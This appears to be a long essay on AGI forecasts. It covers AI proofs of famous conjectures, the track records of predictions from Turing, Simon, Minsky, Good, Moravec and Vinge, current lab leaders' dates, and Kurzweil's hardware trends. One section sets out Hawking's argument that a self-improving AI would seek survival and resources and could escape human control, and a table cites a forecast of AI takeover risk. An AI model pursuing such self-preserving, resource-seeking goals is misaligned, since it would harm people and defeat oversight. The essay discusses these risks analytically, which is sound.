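Brian Leiter, a legal philosopher who runs Leiter Reports, objects that language models decide legal cases more like law students than like judges, a claim researchers can test. Judges sometimes rely on political or economic considerations that they leave out of their written opinions, so a model trained on those opinions doesn't learn the real reasons. A commenter replied that this shows ignorance, not a lack of intelligence. The distinction hardly matters to someone who wants to predict a court's decision, and the example shows how gaps in the written record can limit a capable system.

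### The mathematical record

When the exchange appeared, AI's achievements in research mathematics were modest. Models had solved some of the many problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Leiter Reports quotes the researchers behind one set of solutions, who warned that the right expert could easily have solved any of them. Several supposedly new solutions turned out to be in the literature already. One was an offhand remark in a 1981 paper whose authors seemed not to have noticed that they had solved the problem. So even when a problem is considered open, a model could have seen the answer.

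Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) describes a rare case in which an AI system's full results were reported. Javier Gómez-Serrano and other mathematicians tried AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, on 67 problems. It slightly improved the best known result on 23, matched it on 36 and fell short on eight. An announcement listing only the 23 improvements would have been accurate but given a very different impression.

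In August 2026, Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* reported that a staff member had asked an unreleased version of Claude to attempt the Riemann hypothesis. This is the 1859 conjecture that the nontrivial zeros of the Riemann zeta function all lie on one line. If true, it would tightly limit how the prime numbers are distributed. Claude did not prove it, but raised the proven minimum share of zeros on the line from 41.6% to 67.2%. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* judged that the hypothesis was no closer to being solved.

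In September an OpenAI model proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can break down. This settled one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth a million dollars. In October the company's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus.

On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it a day later. Dozens of people had compiled the code, two independent tools had confirmed that it proved the right statement, and several separate checkers had accepted the proof.

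The proof answers one form of the worry that AI's successes are selected. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who says that one could previously suspect AI of solving famous problems that happened to suit it. But people had named the Riemann hypothesis in advance, more often than any other problem, as a sign of dangerously advanced AI. We still do not know how many other famous problems the same models have tried and failed to solve.

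### Human help and computing power

In an account quoted by Mowshowitz, Alpöge describes substantial contributions from both himself and Claude. He had the idea of combining two approaches that worked in a simplified setting, and steered the work towards a similar situation in the real problem. Then, he writes, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". He credits Claude with a surprising choice of how many times to repeat a construction called a theta lift, which was a central step.

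In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude*, Marcus (2026) calls the result amazing but denies that it shows AGI, because an AGI would not have needed a human guide. That standard is too high. Mathematicians had failed to prove the hypothesis for 167 years, so a system could need help with it and still be at human level. The August result is better evidence of what Claude can do alone, since it followed from a simple request.

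Marcus also compares the proof to Deep Blue's victory at chess, a special-purpose success that did not carry over to much else. He is right that the method relied on Lean and Mathlib, a library of more than two million lines of formal mathematics that people had built over years. But unlike Deep Blue, which was narrow AI, Claude is a general-purpose model that also writes software and answers questions about law. In *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, Yates (2026) sees the proof as the moment when AI overtook people in perhaps the most difficult mental endeavour.

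It is less clear where the Navier–Stokes result came from. According to Computational Complexity (2026), a blog on theoretical computer science, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster announced related progress with Alpöge only hours before OpenAI's announcement, building on a programme that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had started. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* reports both rumours about the proof's source and OpenAI's denial of all the allegations. The dispute affects how much of the achievement can be credited to the model, but not whether the proof is correct.

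The cost is unknown too. The Grey Enlightenment post *You couldn’t have proved the Riemann hypothesis on a $200/month Claude/GPT plan* (2026) points out that Alpöge did not disclose how much of Anthropic's computing power he used. The proof shows that the system can do such work, but without that figure readers cannot tell whether anyone outside a large laboratory could afford it.

### Which of the critics' claims still hold

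In February a commenter with a doctorate in AI wrote on Leiter Reports that there was no evidence that language models could produce original proofs, and no reason to expect any. The commenter thought models could only interpolate, or fill in gaps between examples they had seen. The proofs that models produced in late 2026 refute the prediction, whether or not the process behind them counts as interpolation.

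Quattrociocchi and colleagues had claimed, more carefully, that AI's successes came from recombining known techniques, sometimes on obscure problems. The problems are no longer obscure, but it is harder to say whether the techniques are new. Marcus had heard of no new concepts in the Riemann proof, while Alpöge describes new ideas in it. The written proof runs to 250,000 pages, and *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard as saying, "At the minute, we don’t even know why the theorem is true." Mathematicians will have to digest the argument before they can settle whether its techniques are new.

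In programming, agents now often finish work that would take a skilled person a day or more, so the claim that models struggle with long tasks no longer holds there. The Riemann project lasted months, but Alpöge guided it, so it is weaker evidence that a model can sustain a long task without help.

Models still depend on people to choose their tasks, but much less to evaluate and correct their work when a computer can check it, as Lean does for proofs. Marcus and Yudkowsky, who draw very different conclusions from the Riemann proof, agree that checking was essential. Marcus stresses that few fields outside mathematics allow such checking. Yudkowsky expects the methods to work for anything that people can definitely test, including improvements to AI itself.

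The lack of persistent goals is still a fair description of most products. An agent pursues a goal during a task, then stops.

The critics' claim about reliability has held up best. In February a commenter on Leiter Reports described a test by the statistician Gary Smith, who asked models to draw a possum and label its body parts. The models drew the animal well, but a label such as "ear" might point to a foot. An engineer in the discussion blamed the way developers had attached vision to language models, and expected a solution within one to three years. In November Google researchers published *Humanity's First Exam*, a set of questions that people find easy. The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single try, but averaged 86% when they had to answer consistently across repeats and close variants. Most wrong answers came from errors of visual perception.

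Small error rates matter in long tasks. If a system gets each step right 97% of the time and nothing catches its mistakes, it will complete a 20-step task without error only about 54% of the time (0.97^20). If a checker rejects every wrong step and the system can try again, mistakes only slow it down. This helps explain how models can prove famous conjectures and still be unreliable at office work that nobody checks.

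They can also misjudge their own abilities. Mowshowitz reports that Claude put the chance of a proof of the Riemann hypothesis within a 40-day window at 0.05% and called any estimate above 0.5% "badly miscalibrated".

### Facts and definitions

Some of the dispute is about facts that researchers can measure, such as how often models contradict themselves, how long they can work without help and how well they do in unfamiliar situations. Since February, the evidence has moved towards Chen and colleagues' view, especially for tasks with checkable results, but it still supports the critics on consistency. If models became as consistent as people, Quattrociocchi and colleagues would lose one of their main arguments.

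Other parts of the dispute would remain. Maudlin and Feser would not accept any amount of good output as sufficient, and someone who thinks AGI must choose its own aims would still reject a system that waits for instructions. The philosopher Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini, who commented on Leiter Reports, thought in February that models had reached human-level intelligence more than two years earlier. He and Leiter had access to the same public evidence about the models, so much of their disagreement must be about what counts as intelligence.

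Chen and colleagues' conclusion that AGI has arrived is reasonable by their own definition, which takes one person as the standard and excludes physical skills, and the proofs have strengthened it. This does not show that AGI has arrived by a definition such as LEAP's, which requires professional-level work in every office occupation, because a proof in number theory is poor evidence that a model can prepare a company's tax return.

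*Turing cycles* (2026), a philosopher's response to the Nature article, argues that the question is flawed because human-level intelligence consists of many related abilities, so the answer can be yes in one sense and no in another. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026) also denies that general intelligence is a single capacity, and expects AI's abilities to be uneven even within one field. If so, there may be no single date on which machines pass the human level in everything.

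## Forecasts by individual researchers and how earlier ones turned out

People have been predicting when machines will reach human-level intelligence since 1950, and many of the predicted dates have passed. To check a forecast, we need to know what was supposed to happen and by when. Few of the famous forecasts are clear on both, and later writers have taken some of them out of context.

### Turing's forecast for 2000

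Turing made the oldest and most precise of the early forecasts in 1950. He believed that by about 2000, computers with about 10⁹ bits (125 megabytes) of storage would play the imitation game so well that a typical judge, after five minutes of questioning, would identify the machine correctly no more than 70% of the time.

No program had met Turing's standard by 2000. In 2014 a chatbot posing as a thirteen-year-old Ukrainian boy fooled 33% of the judges at an event in London, but they could attribute its ignorance and poor English to the persona. A 2025 experiment by Jones and Bergen is much better evidence that a machine has met the standard, because judges correctly identified GPT-4.5 as the machine only 27% of the time. Turing was right that machines would get there, but his date was about 25 years too early.

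He was roughly right about the hardware of 2000, when an ordinary personal computer had more than 125 megabytes of disk space. But he was wrong to think 125 megabytes would be enough. Llama 3.1, which also beat his threshold in 2025, has 405 billion adjustable numbers and needs several thousand times as much storage.

Turing also predicted that by the end of the twentieth century "general educated opinion" would have changed so much that one could speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted. Many people now speak this way, but philosophers such as Feser still deny that machines think.

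### Simon and the work that people would keep

Herbert Simon's best-known forecast is that within twenty years machines would be capable "of doing any work that a man can do". Writers usually date it to 1965, but Muehlhauser (2016), who traced many early forecasts to their sources for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, dates it to 1960. No machine came close by either resulting deadline, 1985 or 1980.

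Muehlhauser doubts that Simon had human-level AI in mind, because the same passage says that people would keep a comparative advantage in many jobs. But comparative advantage does not require people to be better than machines at anything. For example, if a machine can process 100 invoices or repair two engines in a day, and a person can process ten invoices or repair one engine, the machine is better at both jobs. But the machine gives up 50 invoices for each engine it repairs, while the person gives up only ten, so it makes sense to leave repairs to the person. Simon could consistently hold that machines would be able to do everything and that people would still have jobs, so his remark about comparative advantage does not show that he meant something less than human-level AI.

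Simon's essay also contains a second forecast, which turned out better. He expected people to keep doing work on rough ground, some kinds of unstructured problem solving, and face-to-face services. Langlois (2002), in *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work*, judged that the essay's predictions had held up remarkably well. Language models have since made the prediction about problem solving look less secure.

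In a 1957 talk, Simon had also predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. It took forty.

### Minsky and a disputed quotation

Marvin Minsky of MIT said in 1961 that machines might surpass us in general intelligence "within our lifetime". He was 33 at the time and died in 2016. In 1967 he was more definite, writing that within a generation "few compartments of intellect will remain outside the machine's realm" and the problem of creating AI would be "substantially solved". If a generation is about 30 years, this forecast had failed by 1997, although it would be much easier to defend as a description of 2026.

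*Shaky, the first electronic person* (Darrach, 1970), published in Life magazine, quoted Minsky as saying that "in from three to eight years" there would be a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being, able to read Shakespeare, grease a car, play office politics, tell a joke and have a fight. This is the boldest forecast attributed to Minsky, though he may not have made it. Other researchers reportedly found it a little hopeful and suggested 15 years instead.

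Minsky denied having said it and wrote a long rebuttal. Muehlhauser gives several reasons to distrust the article. It calls Alan Turing "Ronald", misspells the name of the robot Shakey, and claims the robot could explore the moon for months, when it could barely get down a straight corridor. Darrach also describes watching the robot push a block off a platform, but Bert Raphael, who worked on the project, said the team was changing computers during Darrach's visit and never demonstrated anything.

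Minsky later said he had shared the view of his colleague John McCarthy, who expected an intelligent system in "four to four hundred years". However, the earliest record Muehlhauser found of Minsky endorsing this view dates from 1981, so we cannot be sure what he thought in 1970. The 1970 quotation should not count as a failed forecast by Minsky, although his 1967 statement should.

### Good's moving date

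I. J. Good changed his forecast several times. In 1959 he guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", or from about 1972 to 1989. In 1962 he chose 1978, and by 1970 his estimate was 1994, give or take ten years. The central dates were 20, 16 and 24 years away when he gave them.

His most quoted forecast is in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century, meaning one far better than any person at all intellectual activities. Nobody did, but "more probable than not" could mean a probability only slightly above one half, and a single miss is weak evidence against such an estimate. His 1962 guess of a particular year was bolder and failed more clearly.

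Good predicted much more accurately how such a machine would work. He expected a very large artificial neural network that had a great many parts operating at once, was skilled in ordinary language, and was trained partly by positive and negative reinforcement. All of this describes present language models, though he also suggested connecting the artificial neurons by tiny radio transmitters. He was too optimistic about hardware speed, writing that by about 1980 large computers would "surely" run at a billion pulses per second, which commercial processors reached around 2000.

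### Moravec and Vinge

The roboticist Hans Moravec opened his book *Mind Children* with the belief that robots with human intelligence "will be common within fifty years" (quoted in Kirkus Reviews, 1988). That forecast runs to 2038, so it cannot yet be judged.

Moravec estimated how much computing the brain does, then worked out when computers of that power would be affordable. *Robot Predictions Evolution* (Moravec, 2004) describes how his dates changed. In 1974 he thought that a project on the scale of the Apollo moon landings could assemble the necessary hardware in about ten years. By the end of the 1970s he expected it to take about 20 years, with the kind of effort put into weapons laboratories. In the 1980s he gave up on special projects and instead estimated that a $10,000 computer would have the necessary power by about 2020 or 2030.

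For that estimate he compared the retina with computer vision programs and concluded that detecting edges and motion takes about a billion operations per second. He scaled this up by the number of neurons to get 10 trillion for the whole brain. He later scaled by volume instead, because most neurons in the brain are larger than those in the retina, and got 100 trillion. The tenfold difference shows how uncertain the method is, even if the retina figure is right.

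Hans Moravec's hardware forecasts did well. In *Mind Children*, he expected a $10 million supercomputer to perform 10 trillion operations per second before 2010, and in 2004 a university in Virginia achieved this by linking 1,100 Macintosh computers for about $6 million. By 2017 a graphics card costing about $700 could perform about 11 trillion arithmetic operations per second, so a $10,000 computer could reach that speed earlier than he had forecast. But this hardware did not lead to robots with human intelligence. In a later article, *Rise of the Robots*, he expected robot brains to start rivalling human intelligence by 2050.

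Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, based his forecast largely on the same hardware trend. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) wrote that "within thirty years, we will have the technological means to create superhuman intelligence". Those thirty years ended in 2023. But Vinge knew that enthusiasts had been making such promises for thirty years, so he added that he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030, which is still four years away.

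Vinge also said that a levelling off of hardware progress in the early 2000s would count against his forecast. He expected this to happen if superhuman intelligence was impossible, because people would be unable to automate the design of ever more complex machines. Progress did not level off. He also counted networks of people and computers, and people closely linked to computers, as possible forms of superhuman intelligence. A reader could therefore judge that his forecast has already come true, or apply a stricter definition and wait until 2030.

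### Forecasts that were too slow

Forecasters have also underestimated the pace of progress. In 1997, soon after Deep Blue's victory at chess, the astrophysicist Piet Hut told the New York Times that it might be a hundred years or more before a computer beat people at Go. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players, in 2016. The commenter who in February 2026 saw no reason to expect original proofs from language models was proved wrong within months.

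Geoffrey Hinton, who helped to develop neural networks, has predicted one advance too early and, by his own later judgment, another too late. In 2016 he said that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years and that people should stop training new radiologists. The number of radiologists in the United States has grown since. In 2023 he said that he had once thought machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more, but no longer thought so.

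It is too early to judge some sceptical forecasts from the same period. IEEE Spectrum's *Human-Level AI Is Right Around the Corner—or Hundreds of Years Away* (2017) asked ten people when computers would be as capable as the brain. The economist Robin Hanson expected it within about a century if researchers copied brains into software, and in two to four centuries otherwise. Gary Marcus thought it could be 20 to 50 years before machines could read, comprehend and "reason about novel situations as fluently as people can".

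Hanson's longer estimate looks far too slow, since language models have come a long way in nine years without copying a brain. Marcus's range starts in 2037, and recent results on puzzles with unfamiliar rules suggest that even this may be too late, but they cover only part of what he described. The roboticist Rodney Brooks rewrote the question to ask about machines "recognizably as intelligent and as conscious as humans", and answered that they were well over 100 years away. Nobody can score the part about consciousness, because there is no agreed test for it.

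In 1963, the information theorist Claude Shannon wrote that predictions are usually too conservative because people extend the past in a straight line, while technology tends to grow exponentially. This explains Hut's mistake better than Simon's, because Simon predicted faster progress than occurred.

### Studies of the record

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, analysed a database of 95 predictions. Experts and non-experts alike most often predicted that AI would arrive in 15 to 25 years. A forecast in that range is soon enough to interest an audience, but few people will hold the forecaster to it when the date comes. Good's three estimates all fit this pattern.

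The study also reported that experts' predictions were indistinguishable from those of non-experts, but Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, traced this result to a mistake in how a spreadsheet was built and read. Armstrong and Sotala agreed, so it is an open question whether the experts in that database did better than the non-experts. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (2014), a set of case studies, found that experts were generally overconfident and concluded that explicit models do better than expert judgement.

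The Maes–Garreau law is the suspicion that forecasters place AGI just within their own lifetimes, in time to benefit from it. Armstrong and Sotala found no good evidence for it in their data. Some famous cases seem to fit, since Turing would have been 88 in 2000 and Moravec will be 89 for most of 2038. But anyone under 50 who predicts AGI in thirty years is naming a date they will probably live to see, whatever their motives. A better test is whether forecasters predict shorter waits as they age. Good's predicted wait instead grew from 20 years when he was 42 to 24 years when he was 53.

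The research group AI Impacts points out that forecasts differ by a century or so, so many must be badly wrong, but that the distribution as a whole could still be informative. A more worrying sign is that recent predictions are distributed much like older ones, apart from the very oldest. We would expect the distribution to change if forecasters were learning from events.

All these studies depend on which forecasts people happened to collect. Muehlhauser examined 65 individual forecasts and found that about 70% came from three groups: five from the earliest AI scientists, 18 from a close circle of futurists that formed in the 1990s, and 23 from one series of interviews in 2011 and 2012. Contractors had assembled the collection for an institute that one of those futurists co-founded, and they may have found mainly the forecasts that circulated among people they knew.

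Most early AI papers give no date, and sceptics had less reason to publish one. In a 1972 survey of 67 computer scientists, only 27% expected human-level machines within 20 years and 42% thought they would take more than 50, a more cautious view than the famous quotations suggest. After the early hopes failed, researchers mostly stopped naming dates. The collection contains only three individual forecasts from 1971 to 1992, two of them by Moravec, and all three are based on trends in computing power.

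The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026), an anonymous website, shows how selection can distort the record. It lists forecasts that failed or are still open, but none that came true, so readers can't use it to calculate how often forecasters are right. It counts the disputed 1970 quotation against Minsky and marks Vinge's forecast as false from 2023, although his stated range runs to 2030.

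### Stephen Hawking on stakes and control

The physicist Stephen Hawking was probably the most famous person to warn about AI, and people often remember him as having predicted disaster. In December 2014 a BBC interviewer asked about his new communication system, which used simple AI to predict his words. He said such primitive AI had been very useful, but full AI "could spell the end of the human race". He feared that it would redesign itself ever faster and that people, limited by slow biological evolution, would be unable to compete.

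He came closest to giving a date at a conference in London in May 2015, where he said that computers would overtake humans within the next 100 years. This forecast can't be proved wrong before 2115, and it is compatible with nearly every other forecast, including Moravec's and most of those by today's company heads.

Hawking answered questions on Reddit in October 2015, and Tegmark (2015) reprints the answers in *Hawking Reddit AMA on AI*. Hawking noted that AI researchers had no consensus on how long human-level AI would take, and he told readers not to trust anyone who claimed to know for sure that it would or would not happen in their lifetime. This advice is a little hard to reconcile with his flat statement in May that computers "will" overtake people within a century, though that forecast covered a longer period than most of his readers' remaining lifetimes.

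His main argument in these answers has nothing to do with dates:

1. If an AI becomes better than people at designing AI, it may improve itself repeatedly without their help, until it exceeds us by more than we exceed snails.
2. Such a system will be extremely good at achieving its goals.
3. If those goals differ from ours, people will suffer even though the system bears them no ill will.
4. Making sure that the goals are compatible might take decades of research, so the research should start long before anyone builds the system.

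Hawking illustrated the third step with a hydroelectric project. The engineer in charge does not hate ants, but the ants drown if their anthill is in the area to be flooded. Hawking said the danger "isn't malice but competence".

A biologist objected that living things compete for resources because natural selection favoured those that did, and that a designed machine need not want to reproduce or take over anything. Hawking agreed that a designed AI could have any goal, but he cited the AI researcher Steve Omohundro's argument that survival and resources help with almost any goal, so a very intelligent system would probably seek both. This answers the objection as stated, but it assumes that the system pursues its goal without limits, and designers might be able to avoid building such a system.

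He said in 2015 that the arrival of human-level AI was likely to be the best or the worst thing ever to happen to humanity. At a technology conference in Lisbon in November 2017, four months before he died, he again said that it could be the best or worst event in the history of our civilisation and that we did not know which. He also thought machines could give everyone a life of leisure if people shared the wealth, but that the trend so far was towards greater inequality.

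Hawking was known for his work on black holes and did no research in AI. The argument about self-improvement came from Good, and the one about resources from Omohundro. Hawking's fame is therefore not evidence for any date, and the argument about control has to be judged on its merits. A late arrival of AGI would not refute that argument, since it would only leave more time for the research he asked for.

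### Forecasts by people working on AI today

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said in October 2026 that he expected AGI in two to three years, or by 2028 or 2029. Kanchwala (2026), in *'It's Soon'*, reports this from a Wall Street Journal profile, which says that earlier in 2026 he had expected it in three to five years. Other outlets give different figures for his earlier view. His forecast date has moved earlier, whereas Good's moved later as the years passed. Hassabis could be responding to real progress, the general excitement, or both.

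Hassabis defines AGI as a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. His proposed "Einstein test" is to train a system only on knowledge available up to 1911 and see whether it can derive general relativity, as Einstein did by 1915. The test would be hard to run because very little text survives from before 1911 compared with what developers now use for training, and a few later documents included by mistake could give away the answer. The test is also more demanding than his definition, since almost no human could pass it. Even so, passing it would show brilliance only in physics, which is not enough to establish the full range of human abilities.

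The table sets his forecast beside others. The dates of the statements matter, because opinions have been changing quickly.

| Person | What they expect | When | Statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | AGI, with the full range of human cognitive abilities | 2028 or 2029 | October 2026, reported by Kanchwala |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | AI "better than almost all humans at almost all tasks" | 2027 or early 2028 | January 2025, reported by Kanchwala |
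| Sam Altman, OpenAI | An automated AI researcher, as a company goal | March 2028 | October 2025, OpenAI broadcast |
| Elon Musk, xAI | AI smarter than any one person | End of 2026, or 2027 | January 2026, World Economic Forum |
| Paul Christiano, AI safety researcher | A "high risk" that AI takes over | By late 2029 | November 2026, reported by Forbes Australia |
| Geoffrey Hinton, University of Toronto | Superintelligence | Sooner than expected | November 2026, reported by Forbes Australia |
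| Yann LeCun, formerly of Meta | Human-level AI, using new methods that model the physical world | Several years, perhaps a decade | October 2024, public lecture |
| Gary Marcus, cognitive scientist | AGI | Not yet here, despite the Riemann proof | November 2026, his blog |
| Rodney Brooks, roboticist | Machines as intelligent and conscious as people | After 2117 | June 2017, IEEE Spectrum |

Five of the nine forecasts include a year before 2030, but each concerns a different event. For example, an automated AI researcher might be unable to run a shop, and a system smarter than any one person might still be worse than specialists at most jobs. Christiano's statement, which is about danger, implies that he sees a substantial chance of very capable AI by 2029, but he could still think a later date more likely. Ray Kurzweil bases his forecast of 2029 on trends in computing power, and has held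 it for much longer than the others have held theirs.

Musk's forecast will be among the first that can be checked. In March 2024 he said that AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025, so he has already postponed the date by a year or two. Brooks has kept a public list of dated predictions about AI, robots and space travel since 2018, and he scores them every January.

### Commercial interests and changing definitions

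Hassabis, Amodei, Altman and Musk lead companies that need enormous investment, and a forecast that AGI is close helps them attract money and staff. Researchers felt a similar pressure long before these companies existed. Muehlhauser quotes Patrick Winston of MIT, who said in 1982 that when funding was scarce, AI researchers had been "locked into ever-increasing exaggeration".

The same people also see unreleased models and internal results, so they may know things outsiders do not. Their interest doesn't prove them wrong, but it is a reason to look for independent evidence. Sceptics have interests too. LeCun has founded a company to develop an alternative to language models, and Marcus has built much of his public reputation by criticising them. Christiano's and Hinton's warnings are harder to explain as salesmanship, though people who already worry about AI are more likely to speak at events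 about its risks.

Selection bias affects current forecasts as it did the old ones. Journalists report that a laboratory head expects AGI in two years, but they seldom report on engineers who have no opinion. People who expect AGI soon are also more likely to join a company trying to build it, so its staff would tend to predict early dates even if nobody exaggerated.

Changing definitions make it harder still to say who was right. The date Amodei forecast falls between January 2027 and January 2028. If "almost all tasks" includes plumbing and nursing, his forecast will almost certainly be wrong. If the phrase covers only work at a computer, the outcome will depend on how reliable a system has to be. Kanchwala says that the definitions differ and that "agreement on a number doesn't prove it right".

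A machine can achieve what a forecaster predicted without having the general intelligence the forecaster thought it would need. According to an account Muehlhauser quotes, young AI scientists in the 1950s and 1960s believed that capturing the essence of great chess would mean capturing the core of human intellect. Deep Blue later won at chess without being a general intelligence. Similarly, a machine that derived general relativity might be unable to do an accountant's job.

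## Kurzweil's forecast from trends in computing power

Ray Kurzweil has kept to the same two dates for decades. In 1999 he predicted that a machine would pass the Turing test by 2029, and in 2005 that the singularity, when people merge with AI and their intelligence expands enormously, would come around 2045. Kurzweil invented reading machines for blind people and early music synthesisers. He began tracking the price of computing around 1980, because he wanted to launch his products at the right time. Like Moravec, he reasons from hardware:

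1. The amount of computing that a dollar buys grows exponentially, and keeps growing when one kind of hardware replaces another.
2. The brain performs a finite number of operations per second.
3. Affordable hardware will therefore pass that number at a date we can calculate.
4. Software that makes equally good use of the hardware will follow soon afterwards.

### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, plotted the speed per $1,000 of 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century. The machines used five successive technologies: electromechanical parts, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, covers only the last of these. Speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years from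 1950 to 1966, and every year by 2001. Kurzweil's curve therefore bent upwards on a logarithmic scale, where steady exponential growth would make a straight line.

He attributes the growth to feedback, since engineers use existing computers to design new ones. In his model, computing power per dollar is proportional to the world's knowledge of how to build computers, and that knowledge grows at a rate proportional to computing power per dollar. Knowledge therefore grows at a rate proportional to its current level, so both quantities grow exponentially. If spending on computers also grows exponentially, the rate of growth rises too, and Kurzweil calls the result "double exponential" growth.

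The result depends on the assumption that twice the knowledge gives twice the power. If power instead grew only with the square root of knowledge, because each improvement was harder to find than the last, the same equations with constant spending would make power grow linearly. Kurzweil considers his assumption cautious, because separate inventions multiply each other's effects. The historical curve supports him, but the model gives no independent reason to expect the curve to continue.

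Later figures show rapid growth but no further acceleration. Kurzweil writes in *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024) that a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing power in 2023 as in 2005, and that the amount a dollar buys doubles about every sixteen months. If it had doubled every year, it would have grown about 260,000-fold over those 18 years. In Science Friday's *‘The Singularity Is Nearer,’ Says Futurist Ray Kurzweil* (2024), he calls the graph "an absolutely straight line", although in 2001 he stressed that it was not straight.

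### How many operations a brain performs

In 2001 Kurzweil estimated the brain's computing power at 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second by multiplying 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections per neuron and 200 calculations per second per connection. He thought this was probably too high. The main uncertainty is whether one "calculation" captures what a connection does each time it carries a signal. The true figure is higher if chemical processes inside the neuron also matter, and lower if much of the brain's activity is redundant.

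Other estimates of how many operations the brain performs per second vary widely. The *Singularity is Near Epilogue*, from Kurzweil's 2005 book, gives 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁹. Bostrom told IEEE Spectrum that the cortex alone might perform 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸. Moravec's later figure for the whole brain was 10¹⁴.

Kurzweil forecast in 2001 that $1,000 would buy computing power equivalent to one human brain around 2023. By the figure he gave Science Friday in 2024, $1,000 bought about 1.35 × 10¹⁴ calculations per second, roughly 1/150 of the forecast amount. The comparison may be unfair, because his 2001 curve assumed a kind of calculation, suited to neural networks, that costs at most a hundredth as much as an ordinary one. If the 2024 figure counts ordinary calculations, this difference in cost accounts for most of the shortfall. Otherwise, the hardware was about seven doublings short, or nearly ten years behind.

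In the same interview he said that matching people would take "about a trillion calculations per second". If he meant the whole brain, the figure is 20,000 times lower than his 2001 estimate, and hardware costing about eight dollars would already have been enough. He may have meant a trillion calculations per second per dollar, the unit on his graph. At one doubling every sixteen months, computers would reach that level around 2028.

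### How much an error moves the date

A millionfold gain takes about 20 doublings, because 2²⁰ is 1,048,576. An estimate of the brain that is a hundred times too low delays the date by between six and seven doublings, and one that is a thousand times too low delays it by about ten. The delay in years depends on how long each doubling takes:

| Time per doubling | Millionfold gain | Delay from a hundredfold error | Delay from a thousandfold error |
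|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 20 years | 7 years | 10 years |
| 16 months | 27 years | 9 years | 13 years |
| 24 months | 40 years | 13 years | 20 years |

Kurzweil argues that even very large errors in his estimate of the brain's computing power would shift his dates by relatively few years. For example, if the brain needs a hundred times more computing power than he assumed, and computing power per dollar doubles every sixteen months, a hardware date of 2029 becomes 2038. The argument holds as long as growth stays fast, but if a doubling came to take five years, the same error would delay the date by 33 years. The argument also covers only hardware, since nobody can say how many doublings would make up for a missing idea in software.

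### What should happen by 2029

Kurzweil has described the 2029 milestone in several ways. He originally forecast that a machine would pass a valid Turing test, which he believed required human mastery of language and common sense. In 2002 he and the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor bet $20,000 on the outcome, and they negotiated rules that Kurzweil calls much harder than those of other versions of the test. In 2017 he told IEEE Spectrum that by 2029 computers would match and then exceed people in the areas where people were still superior. By 2025, according to TWiT's *Beyond AGI*, he was defining AGI as matching "what an expert in every field can do, all at the same time".

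The broad version is not entirely new. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), an essay on Kurzweil's ideas, reports that he has repeatedly said that by 2029 an AI will do everything any human can do. Kurzweil also connects the two versions in *The Singularity is Nearer*, where he argues that a machine able to pass his test will be far better than the best people in most fields, and will have to hide this to seem human.

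Even so, one version of the forecast could prove right and another wrong. GPT-4.5 passed a five-minute Turing test in 2025, four years before the forecast date, without being an expert in every field. A system could also do most office work but fail a long interrogation by skilled judges because of its manner. Anyone who judges the forecast in 2029 will have to specify which version they mean.

### Why 2045

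Kurzweil borrowed "singularity" from physics as a metaphor for a change too large for our present intelligence to comprehend. He does not think that progress will become infinitely fast in 2045. In an October 2025 lecture covered in MIT SHASS's *Ray Kurzweil ’70 reinforces his optimism in tech progress* (2025), he said that in the 2030s molecule-sized robots would enter the brain through its capillaries and connect it to the cloud. He also said that by 2045, once people had fully merged with AI, their intelligence would "expand a millionfold".

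The date itself comes from a calculation in his 2005 book, which AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015) reconstructs:

1. All human brains together perform about 10²⁶ calculations per second, or 10¹⁶ for each of ten billion people.
2. In the early 2030s, $1,000 will buy 10¹⁷ calculations per second, and the world will spend about $1 trillion a year on computing. A year's new computers will therefore match all human brains.
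3. By the mid-2040s, $1,000 will buy 10²⁶ calculations per second. A year's new computers will then be a billion times as powerful as all human brains.
4. Only the change in the mid-2040s is profound enough to count as the singularity.

AI Impacts sees no clear reason for choosing a billion. Adding machines equal to all of humanity's brains each year might already transform the world. *Machines of Loving Grace* quotes Kurzweil as predicting a billionfold gain in intelligence by 2045. He now predicts a millionfold gain by the same date, which is ten fewer doublings.

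The third step also needs growth to accelerate sharply. Going from 10¹⁷ to 10²⁶ takes 30 doublings, or roughly one every five months for about 13 years. At Kurzweil's more recent rate of one doubling every sixteen months, they would take 40 years and end in the early 2070s. His 2045 date is therefore much less secure than his 2029 date, unless AI speeds up the design of computers or people accept a much smaller gain.

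### Kurzweil's record

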